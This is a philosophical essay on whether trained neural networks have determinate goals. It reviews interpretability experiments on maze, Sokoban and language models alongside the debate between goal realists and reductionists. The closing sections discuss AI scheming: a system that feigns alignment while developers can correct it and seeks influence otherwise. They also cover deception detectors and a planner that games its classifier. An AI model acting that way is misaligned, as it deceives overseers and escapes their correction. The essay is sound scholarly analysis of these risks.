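Butlin uses history differently, to distinguish systems that have goals from systems that only have functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it isn't an agent. AlexNet, a network that learned to label photographs, also has a function, but each answer it gave in training was simply right or wrong and didn't affect which picture came next. A reinforcement learning agent's moves affect what it sees next, and methods such as Q-learning favour moves that make later rewards possible. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it has learned to produce its outputs by a process sensitive to their value as means to later success. A network that has finished training still counts, because this process explains what it does.

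Only some kinds of history can give a thing a purpose, because things can last as a result of their effects without having one. Butlin gives the example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. On Nicholas Shea's theory, which Butlin draws on, functions can come from either natural selection or learning from feedback.

Butlin also considers a network that learns to copy a reinforcement learning agent. Its trainers show it what the agent did in many situations and correct it until it does the same. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to the outcomes of its actions. He accepts that "swampman", a perfect replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp, would likewise not be an agent at first.

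In principle, the copy could end up with the same weights as the original. The two networks would then make the same moves in every maze and respond identically to every intervention, but on Butlin's view only one of them would be an agent with a goal. Only their training records would distinguish them, and those records would not change any prediction about what either network will do.

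## What researchers have found inside trained agents

Koch, Langosco and their colleagues trained fifteen maze networks, each with the cheese confined to a region of a different size in the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these networks to look for its goals. During its training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares. The network is small by today's standards, with 3.5 million weights, but Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation inside a trained policy network.

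Mini and colleagues first tested the agent's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the cheese was outside its usual region and the agent had to choose between a route to the cheese and a route to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the corner, a few steps from the fork between the routes, or close to the fork in a straight line. Together, these three distances predicted its choice 82.4 percent of the time. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising because a wall may block the way, so only the number of steps should matter to an agent whose sole goal is to reach the cheese quickly. The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context, although about one choice in six remained unexplained.

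About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called *channels*. Each grid corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues then inspected the channels by eye and found eleven with high values wherever the cheese was.

To find out whether the network used these channels, the researchers replaced the channels' contents with those from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they register the cheese's location, the swap should change nothing when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. So the channels affect the agent's choice mostly, but not only, through the cheese's location. A broader test covering every open square of 30 mazes found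 a weaker contrast. Swaps from mazes with the cheese anywhere shifted the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26 percent on average, compared with 0.88 percent for swaps from mazes with the cheese in the same place.

In the best-known result, Mini and colleagues made a much smaller edit, setting a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a large positive value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. The researchers scored each edit by the typical probability of each step along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, the average score was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so other parts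 of the network must track the cheese too.

The researchers had less success with the corner than with the cheese. They opened a path to the extreme top right of a maze, recorded how the network's activations changed, and added this difference to its activations. This made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting the difference did not make it less likely to. They also identified no channels for the corner like those for the cheese, as one would expect if the corner's location, which never changes, is built into the weights.

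### Where the cheese is and wanting the cheese

Mini and colleagues call the channels they found "goal representations". These channels represent where the cheese is and affect what the agent does, but an agent that had learned to run away from cheese would need similar channels. To pursue the cheese, an agent also needs something that makes it move towards the represented location rather than away from it.

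Another of their experiments suggests that the channels are part of the agent's beliefs rather than its desires. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the difference while the agent chose its moves. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese, and in many mazes it behaved just as it did when they removed the cheese from the picture. The subtraction also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. If the subtraction had removed a desire for cheese, it should have worked wherever the cheese was. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent more likely to go for the cheese.

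The edit that sent the agent to a chosen square may likewise have changed its belief about where the cheese was. The scores can't settle this because they measure only how likely the agent was to take the direct path, not what it did when it found the square empty.

The agent doesn't always go towards the square that its internal state marks as the cheese's location. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the copied location, just as it often ignores real cheese there. This counts against the view that, in such a simple agent, a single state could be both a belief about the cheese and a desire to go there. Something else in the network determines how strongly the cheese influences the agent relative to the corner. An inspector would most want to find that part, because it determines which way the agent goes when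 the two conflict.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays the game well although nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The network runs its layers three times before each move and keeps some of its activations from one move to the next.

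The researchers guessed that if the network planned, it would store information about what was going to happen on each square. They trained one set of probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, if it ever did, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both did far better than probes given only the picture of the board. The comparison matters because a good probe might compute the solution itself instead of reading it from the network.

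When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, growing forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the network started with an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if it was still planning.

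They then built levels with a short and a long solution, in which the unedited agent takes the short one. They edited the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the first square of the long route as the next step. In levels where the edit concerned the agent's own route, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the layer edited. In levels where it concerned a box's route, the edit succeeded in 56 to 81 percent of cases. Edits of similar size in random directions succeeded about 30 percent of the time in the first kind of level and 4 to 32 percent in the second.

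Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and found that they could predict more than 90 percent of its box moves 50 steps ahead. They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Its plan tends to be worse than usual when it begins a circle, and improves faster than usual while it walks. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The circles seem to give the agent time to improve its plan, so counting them as wasted moves would probably understate how goal-directed it is.

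### Decoding is not use

Taufeeque and colleagues also trained probes for other things a planner might store, such as which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. For each probe, they edited the activations until the probe's output changed, then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. They used difficult standard levels, not specially built ones. The first column of figures is an accuracy score (F1), where 100 is perfect. The last column counts an edit as a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

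| What the probe predicts | Accuracy score | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box was almost as accurate as the one for box directions, but editing what it read had hardly any effect. A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, because it follows from information that the network does use. The next box to move can be worked out from the planned paths of all the boxes, and the probe may be doing this. Similarly, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe for the agent's own estimate of future reward was almost perfect, but they suspected this was only because it counted the squares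 the agent was going to step on.

Of the items in the table, the next target is the closest to an immediate goal, and it has the worst scores in every column. From these scores alone, one might conclude that the network follows paths without representing where they lead.

A network may use information even when an edit to it fails. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the same network and found that they could read its plan without probes. Many individual channels stand for a direction, and a high value on a square in a "down" channel means that a box or the agent will move down from there. Editing the channels for the agent's direction worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for the old probe, which had relied partly on channels that merely correlated with the plan. The channels for the agent's direction matter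 only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test included moves on which it was, so 53.2 percent understates their effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues found further evidence that the network uses these path channels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier moves. When they did this to all 59 path channels, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. It fell by 41.3 percent when they erased a random 37 of them, but by only 10.5 percent when they erased the 37 channels that are not part of the plan.

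### A plan and what it is for

These experiments are better evidence of plans than the maze experiments were of goals, but a plan is not a goal either. It is a way to reach one, and the agent may drop it for a better plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a poor plan on the Sokoban network and then stopped editing, in most cases the network worked out a better plan and followed it. The edit had changed the route but left in place whatever made the agent try to get the boxes onto the targets.

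The later work explains how the network makes its plans. The network starts a short piece of path on the squares next to each box and target. Its weights then extend each piece square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes for the same box compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

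Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a *mesa-optimiser* as Hubinger and colleagues define it, a trained network with both an internal search and an explicit objective. The evidence for search is now strong. The 2024 study had found no sign of plans existing side by side and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. The later study found two routes active at once, and when the team disabled the connections through which one suppresses the other, both stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

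The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Some channels mark the targets, but they represent only locations. The path channels work somewhat like estimates of how good each move is, with high values spreading out from the targets. Like the values in a Q-learning table, these can guide an agent to an end without representing what makes that end good. The rule that a box belongs on a target seems to be built into the weights that start paths at targets.

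The agent's preference for short routes is a clearer case. Its training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, and the agent tends to take the shorter of two routes. But the values in the path channels don't fall as a route gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Searching the activations would not reveal a penalty for longer routes, although the agent usually behaves as if it had one.

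### A language model on a grid

The maze and Sokoban networks learned one game each. Arghal and colleagues instead studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI that had learned from text. The model had to find its way through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It received the whole grid as rows of symbols, along with instructions to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible, and it wrote out some reasoning before each move.

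Their probe took some of the model's activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what was on that square. Before the model reasoned, the probe was right about 70 to 75 percent of the time. It found the goal and the agent's position on nearly every grid, but it tended to mark several neighbouring squares as well, and it was poor at identifying walls. On 11-by-11 grids, this probe scored 75.7 percent and a simpler one scored 39.1 percent. Either the model stores its map in a complicated form, or the more powerful probe computed part of the map itself.

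After the model had reasoned, the probe's accuracy dropped to 60 percent, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5 to 66.5 percent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the layout of the grid and towards its next move. If so, an inspector who checked only just before the model acted would be too late to find the goal's location reliably.

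They next tested whether the model acted on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 percent of its moves were the best available according to that map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were right on the decoded one. This suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

These figures are less impressive than they look. About 87 percent of the moves were right on the real grid, so the real grid predicted the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. The model also has only four moves to choose from, so an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance.

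The most informative moves are those on which the map and the real grid disagree. Arghal and colleagues' figures imply that on the smallest grids, nearly 9 percent of moves were right on the real grid and wrong on the map, while only about 1 percent were the reverse. On those grids, the model evidently used information that the probe had missed. On the largest grids, each kind of disagreement made up about 13 percent of moves, so the map is a more plausible explanation of the model's mistakes there. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

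When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys usually help in games. The behaviour resembles that of Koch and colleagues' key-collecting agent, but this model usually left the useless key alone. The map probe had no label for keys, so it can't show whether the model represented the key as something to get or merely tended to move towards it.

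Their interventions were preliminary and mostly failed. They took pairs of 7-by-7 grids with the agent or the goal in different positions, so that the best moves differed, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the symbols for the squares that differed. Copying all the layers at once did change it when done at either the grid symbols or the last point before the answer. Copying never changed the move in 144 control runs, where both grids had the same best move, so the procedure was not just disrupting the model.

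Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread over many layers, which is plausible. But copying every layer at all the symbols of a grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid, and copying every layer just before the answer is almost the same as copying the answer. The successful edits are therefore weak evidence of how the model represents its goal. As with the Sokoban network's "next target", a probe can decode the map, but nobody has yet shown that the model uses that information.

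### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models provide a better example of a state that stands for something the system is going to bring about. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line, so it had not waited until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. The line normally ended with "like a starving rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it ended with "a powerful habit".

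*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* uses this case to define planning. A model plans if it represents a word before writing it and that representation influences the words leading up to it. The second condition rules out information that can be decoded from the model but doesn't influence those earlier words. In the rabbit case, the edit changed both the last word and the words before it, so that the new ending made sense.

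Later work shows why the two conditions need separate tests. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes trained on 1,000 couplets could read information about the coming rhyme better at the last word of the first line and at the line break after it than at later points in the second line. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, only the largest model showed a clear advantage at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the activations at the last word of the first line reliably changed the rhyme in every model tested, but changing them at the line break worked only in some, including Claude Haiku and Gemma3 27B. Even the smallest models showed signs of planning, though weaker ones. A probe applied only at the line break could therefore miss planning that a small model does elsewhere.

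The state for "rabbit" resembles an intention more than the cheese channels do. The cheese channels register something already in the picture, but the word "rabbit" isn't in the prompt, and the line will end with it only if the model writes it there. The state also guides the choice of words leading up to "rabbit", as a person's intention to end on a certain word would.

When a model writes its own text, its prediction of how a line will end helps to produce that ending. Predicting a word and then writing towards it may therefore be hard to tell apart from intending to write it, even if the model is only predicting text, as its original training taught it to do. A clearer difference from human intentions is that the state guides only a single line. The experiment also doesn't show whether the model would keep working towards "rabbit" if something got in the way.

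Even if this is an intention, it is an intention to use a particular means. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose another word that rhymed. The aim of making the couplet rhyme persisted after the edit, just as the Sokoban agent kept pursuing the targets after its plan changed. The experiment located the chosen word but did not show where that aim is held. It might be in another state that nobody edited, in the words "rhyming couplet" in the prompt, or in habits stored in the weights.

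### Reading the task from the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard are more pessimistic about the search. They argue that different systems could pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means, so there may be nothing for a probe to detect. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two artificial tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' centres and spreads differed between tasks. They then trained another classifier to identify which task each network had learned from its raw weights. It did no better than chance, and neither did a more flexible version. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals "are not directly encoded".

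This experiment provides little evidence about agents. On Butlin's account, a network that sorts points into two groups is like AlexNet in having a function but no goals. Calling its training task its "goal" assumes without evidence that the two are the same, and in the maze networks they often differed.

The result also concerns weights, which can be much harder to read than the activations used in the other studies in this area. Two hidden units in a network can swap places, along with their connections, without changing what the network computes, so networks that do exactly the same thing can have very different lists of weights. A classifier with at most 1,000 examples may not learn to recognize that such networks are equivalent. Activations in a network like the maze agent have more structure, because each channel is laid out like the maze.

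The weights of these classifiers must also contain more information than the probe could find, because they determine everything the network does. To learn which task a network was trained on, someone could load its weights and test it on points from both tasks. This would fail only if networks trained on one task were equally good at the other. The test would then fail because the two tasks don't lead to different behaviour, not because the network's goal is hidden.

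Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about different internal means does not depend on this experiment, and it is a serious problem for anyone hoping to build one goal detector for all systems. But it doesn't show that any particular system contains nothing to find. When Taufeeque and colleagues checked their results on four more Sokoban networks, they labelled each network's channels by what they predicted about future moves. They found the same kind of planning mechanism in all four. They recognised it by what the channels did, which a probe given only a list of weights can't directly observe.

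## Agents that pursue an end without representing it

In "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1977), a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Daniel Dennett recalls hearing the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to anyone playing against the rival program, because they can count on chasing its queen around the board. The program explicitly represents many things, but none of those representations means anything like "I should get my queen out early".

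Suppose a chess program looks a few moves ahead and picks the move that lets its pieces attack the most squares. A queen in the open attacks more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring it out early, even though its programmers wrote no rule about when to move the queen.

Fodor saw that this was different from the familiar problem that people have countless beliefs they have never thought about. The program acts on this belief in game after game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) gives the standard reply, which distinguishes the data a program works on from the rules it applies to them. No computer can store all of its rules as data, because something has to carry out the stored ones. Fodor's theory therefore allows implicit rules. It requires explicit representations only of the data, such as the positions of the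 pieces, and of any belief or desire that plays a causal role in actual reasoning.

This reply protects the theory by treating "get the queen out early" as a by-product of the program's rules, so Fodor doesn't have to find a representation of it. But he then can't count it among the program's beliefs or goals. The same goes for the Sokoban network, in which the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be built into the weights. On Fodor's view, the network would have explicit plans for getting boxes onto targets, but getting them there would not be one of its goals.

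Another reply is that people explicitly store only a small set of "core" beliefs, which cause their actions, and that the rest follow from these. The chess program's belief about its queen would then not be a core one. Klempner doubts that anyone can separate core beliefs from the rest by asking which ones cause actions. Many people have learned that the sun is 93 million miles away, and may have stored that sentence. Hardly anyone has stored "trees do not light up like fireflies". But if a scavenger hunt offered its top prize for something other than a firefly that lights up like one, nobody would bring a tree, so the second belief can affect what people do just as the first can. Dennett suspected that if you listed a thousand of your most typical beliefs, you might find that none of them was explicitly stored.

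Klempner compares searching for stored beliefs to mistakenly expecting every syndrome to be a disease. Cholera has a single cause, a bacterium, whereas depression is a recognisable pattern that various interacting causes can produce, even in one person. If goals are like depression, an observer could be right that an agent has a goal and still find no single thing inside the agent that is the goal.

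Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give another chess example. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece so that a piece behind it attacks something. A program that searches through possible moves may do this so often that its opponents learn to expect it. The program doesn't need any internal feature for discovered attacks, because each one may result from a separate search that happened to find it was the best move. Smith and colleagues worry that a deception detector would have nothing consistent to detect if a system's deceptions arose this way. They don't think this exact mechanism is very plausible in language models, and offer it only to show that a regular pattern of behaviour need not have a common internal cause.

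In that program, the unrepresented pattern is a means to an end that the code does represent, a high score for the final position. In the maze agent that heads for the corner, the end itself may be unrepresented. Nobody has found anything in the agent that represents the corner as its destination.

An internal state can be closely tied to the pursuit of a goal without representing which goal it is. El-Gaby and colleagues (2024) recorded neurons in the frontal cortex of mice that had learned to visit four rewarded places in a repeating order. Many of the neurons fired according to how far the mouse had got towards its next reward, wherever that was. An observer who saw only these neurons could tell how far the mouse had got, but not which reward it was heading for.

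### An argument that some agents have no determinate goal

These cases suggest an argument for indeterminacy:

1. An agent's goal is determinate only if something in the agent represents it.
2. Some trained networks reliably pursue an end but contain nothing that represents it.
3. So, for these networks, no attribution of a goal is uniquely right.

The conclusion follows, but it can mean either that these networks have no goals or that it is indeterminate which goals they have. If having a goal simply *is* having a representation that drives behaviour, the networks determinately have no goals, and every statement that attributes one to them is false. Their goals are indeterminate only if their behaviour is enough for them to have goals of some kind, but not enough to settle exactly which. The argument therefore suits someone with a mixed view, who uses behaviour to decide whether an agent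 has a goal and looks inside the agent to choose between the remaining candidates.

#### Does a determinate goal need a representation?

The argument for the first premise is that behaviour doesn't always determine which goal an agent has, so something else must. The two reward functions for the corridor lead to the same choices in every possible situation, so if the agent has one rather than the other, it must be because of something other than its behaviour. A representation is the obvious candidate.

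Fodor thought representations could do this because their contents were fully determinate. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, shows how far this view goes with a young child who uses the word "father" and recognises his own father, but gives no sign of having the concepts "male" or "parent". Dennett would say that the child acquires the adult concept gradually, as he learns more. Fodor would say that there is a deep fact, which perhaps nobody could ever discover, about which concept the child has now, and that he may already have the adult one despite failing every test for it. On this view, a state of the maze agent could stand for the corner, and not for the end of the longest corridor, whatever the agent did with it. Dennett doesn't think the view is crazy, but it is hard to see what would make it true of a network whose every weight we can inspect.

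The premise is also stronger than it needs to be, because behavior can distinguish most rival goals. The maze agent that runs to the corner wherever the cheese is doesn't behave like a cheese-seeker, and we can tell this without finding a representation of the cheese or the corner. The right dispositions may be enough to determine which of the two is its goal. A representation wouldn't always help either, since it may itself be ambiguous, as the problem of the frog and the fly shows.

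Belrose and Pope (2024) make a more radical objection in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible scenario, and that a difference in goals that never showed up in any scenario would have "zero practical consequences". If they are right, then when an agent's behaviour across all possible scenarios fits two goals equally well, its representations can't determine which goal it has, because there is no real difference between the two.

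This is true of most of the ties, but "zero practical consequences" is too strong for systems that engineers keep changing. The two corridor agents with different lists of rewards act alike in every maze, but they act differently after the same change to their discount factor. An engineer who wanted to adjust or retrain one would need to know which it was. One could count the adjusted network among the possible scenarios, but then the agent's "behaviour" would already include facts about its internal workings.

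A weaker first premise is still defensible: when two goals lead to the same behaviour on every input, only facts about the agent's workings or its history can make one of them, rather than the other, the agent's goal. Indeterminacy is then still possible, but in far fewer cases than under the original premise.

#### Are there agents with nothing to find?

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, gave the classic argument that a neural network may contain no separate beliefs or desires. They start from an assumption we ordinarily make, which they call *propositional modularity*, that beliefs and desires are separate states with meanings, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Alice, for example, wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either at her office. When she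 goes there, we assume that there is a fact about which desire made her go, and that it might have been only one of them. We also assume that people can lose one belief at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

They then trained a tiny network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" were true. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The network learned all sixteen statements and correctly judged two new ones, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". But every answer involved many of the same weights, and each weight helped to store many statements. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it made no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs' fur had played a part in a particular answer.

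To make the point another way, they trained Network B on the same statements as Network A plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of those differences was the added belief, whereas in a conventional database one could point to the new entry.

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense, but they took no position on whether it does. Their paper is about beliefs, but they say the argument extends to desires. For the maze agent, it would mean that if the same weights make it approach both the cheese and the corner, there may be no fact about which one it was running to when the cheese is in the corner.

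Ramsey and colleagues considered several ways separate beliefs might be hidden in the network. For example, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who understood the system could still delete only that sentence. They conceded that discovering a similar hidden code in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that such a code was likely.

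Interpretability researchers have since tried to meet that burden, with mixed results. The cheese channels in the maze network and the path channels in the Sokoban network are spread over many units, but they have meanings, and editing them changes the agent's behavior roughly as those meanings predict. So training can produce separable states in a network that nobody designed to have them. But these states represent locations and routes. No one has removed an agent's goal alone, as Henry's nap removed only his belief about the keys. That would mean, for example, deleting the maze agent's interest in the cheese without changing its interest in the corner or its skill at mazes.

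Ramsey and colleagues also rejected the idea that a belief is a pattern of activation in the hidden units, because beliefs can last for years, whereas a network has only one such pattern at a time, and only while it is processing an input. This objection matters less for goals than for memories, since a maze agent that formed its goal afresh at every step could still pursue it consistently. But whatever makes it form the same goal each time would have to be in the weights, and Ramsey and colleagues would ask whether anyone could separate that from everything else the weights do.

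Failing to find a representation of a goal is weak evidence that there isn't one, because the tools may have missed it. The evidence is stronger when researchers can explain the behaviour without such a representation, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for the Sokoban agent's preference for shorter routes. A stored penalty on longer routes would add nothing to their explanation. This preference concerns only how the agent reaches its end, but it shows that the second premise could be true of ends as well.

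Perhaps only narrow agents can pursue an end without representing it. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, which can be recovered from the agent's choices. The more varied and complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate the model has to be.

The theorem is about a model of what actions lead to, not about what the agent wants. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent receives each goal as an input. It must register that input somehow to act differently for different goals, but this doesn't show that it has an aim of its own that persists from one instruction to the next. The proof works from the agent's choices, so it also doesn't show that the model is a separate component that a probe could find.

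The second premise is therefore plausible for some of the ends that some simple networks pursue, but nobody has established it for general agents.

### Goal realism and goal reductionism

In AI safety, this dispute grew out of a question about *scheming*, which means pretending to share the developers' aims during training to pursue other aims later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a *counting argument* for expecting AIs to scheme. A system that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well in training will help it survive to pursue that goal. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, and, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

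Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The rules that fit those 992 sums and give wrong answers elsewhere vastly outnumber the rules that are right most of the time, but such networks still generalise. Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, and the weights of these networks were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

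Counting possibilities tells us what to expect only if they are about equally likely, and Belrose and Pope think we have no general right to assume this. The philosopher Michael Huemer would allow the assumption for variables that explain the others. A defender of the counting argument could therefore say that an AI system's goal comes first and explains its behaviour, so we may count goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope call this view *goal realism*. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that talk of goals is just a way of classifying patterns of behaviour. They think an AI system learns many rules of thumb triggered by different situations, and people may choose to sum these up as a goal.

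The first of their three main arguments against goal realism is that a goal slot is inefficient. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that a system whose goal could be swapped for any other would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal, and couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training for one task should therefore mix the goal with the skills. This is a good reason not to expect a goal slot in the maze agent. It is less convincing for an assistant trained to carry out thousands of different instructions, because such a system uses its flexibility all the time. Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that a network's goal is not in a slot. The goal could still be an internal state entangled with others.

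The second argument is that an inner objective may not be the system's goal even when there is one. Belrose and Pope imagine a program that plans operations for a hospital. It asks a language model for $N$ plans, has a classifier estimate how likely each is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. It fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, but it would be misleading to say that its goal is to avoid lawsuits:

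- If $N$ is 1, the classifier has no influence, and the hospital gets whatever the language model suggests.
- If $N$ is fairly small, the hospital gets ordinary surgical plans with a slight preference for cautious ones. What the program does depends at least as much on what the language model tends to propose as on the score.
- If $N$ is enormous, the program finds plans that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

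Belrose and Pope add that even an enormous $N$ wouldn't lead the program to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery. The classifier learned from past plans, and it would not rate a plan that mentions blackmail as safer than one that mentions more cleaning.

The example does show that finding an explicit score inside a system is not enough to predict what the system will do, but it doesn't show that the score is irrelevant. With an enormous $N$, the program pursues a low score very effectively. The mistake was to label that score "risk of a lawsuit" when it measures something like "resemblance to plans that led to lawsuits". A representationalist can accept this, since on that account we have to work out what a state represents from how it works, not from the name a programmer gave it. The program's harmlessness also depends on its parts, since a planner that could predict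 the effects of its plans, and scored those effects instead of the wording, might rate blackmail highly.

Belrose and Pope's third argument is that goal realism makes selection look impossible. They think that people who worry about misaligned goals repeat the mistake Fodor made about evolution and the frog. They argue that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave correctly in all the situations they are likely to meet, and that such systems are aimed at the right things "in every sense that matters in practice". The CoinRun agent is a problem for this view because it behaved correctly in every level it was likely to meet, until the researchers moved the coin. A reductionist can describe the failure as a difference between two behavioural profiles, but can't dismiss it as a philosophical puzzle about content.

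Carlsmith replied that explicit goals clearly help explain what people do. Someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there, and they represent both being there and how the flight will get them there. He thought goal reductionism might fail to capture this. He agreed that if AI systems had goals only in a thin sense, scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis. But he thought a system that planned as strategically as people do, and reasoned about explicit goals, would have goals in a more substantial sense.

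Other readers asked why the distinction matters, since a reductionist can still say that people and AI systems want things. Belrose and Pope did not mean to deny that some AI systems would be well described as having goals. Their attack on goal realism was a fallback argument, in case someone accepted their parallel with overfitting but tried to save the counting argument by treating goals as more basic than behaviour.

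The dispositional account works as a fallback. It treats two schemers with different goals as two systems that would behave differently once they were free to. Counting a schemer's possible goals then means counting ways to behave outside training, which is also what one counts in the bad argument about addition. But the counting argument has a better version that doesn't treat all goals as equally likely. One commenter on the essay pointed out that simple programs leave more of their details free, so counting programs with all their details already favours simple rules, and this predicts that networks will generalise. Whether training also favours scheming is an open question, and the nature of goals doesn't settle it.

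Scheming does not require an explicit goal either. A system could do what its developers want whenever they could correct it, otherwise take whatever steps give it more influence, and find another way whenever someone blocks a step. This system would be dangerous even without a goal slot or anything else in it that represented influence. It would still want influence in Soares's behaviourist sense, and a reductionist would have no reason to deny that it was scheming.

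Reductionism can affect how likely such a system is. If behaviour comes from many rules of thumb, each learned because it earned reward in some kind of situation, it would be surprising if they combined into a consistent plan that was never rewarded in training. Belrose and Pope estimate the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. That figure already looked hard to defend by 2025, when Smith and colleagues cited experiments in which models showed early signs of being able to scheme and modern training methods had failed to eliminate it. They also warn that many apparent cases of deception may be reflexes or role-play, so these experiments don't show that the models had a hidden goal of the kind goal realists have in mind.

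### When a goal is only partly indeterminate

Even if no single description of an agent's goal is uniquely right, some descriptions can still be wrong. Smith and colleagues, who attribute beliefs and desires by how well they predict behaviour, give the example of someone who arrives at the office without their keycard and says that they left it at home. There may be no fact about whether this person believes that the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface or other, but they certainly believe that it is at home and not on the train.

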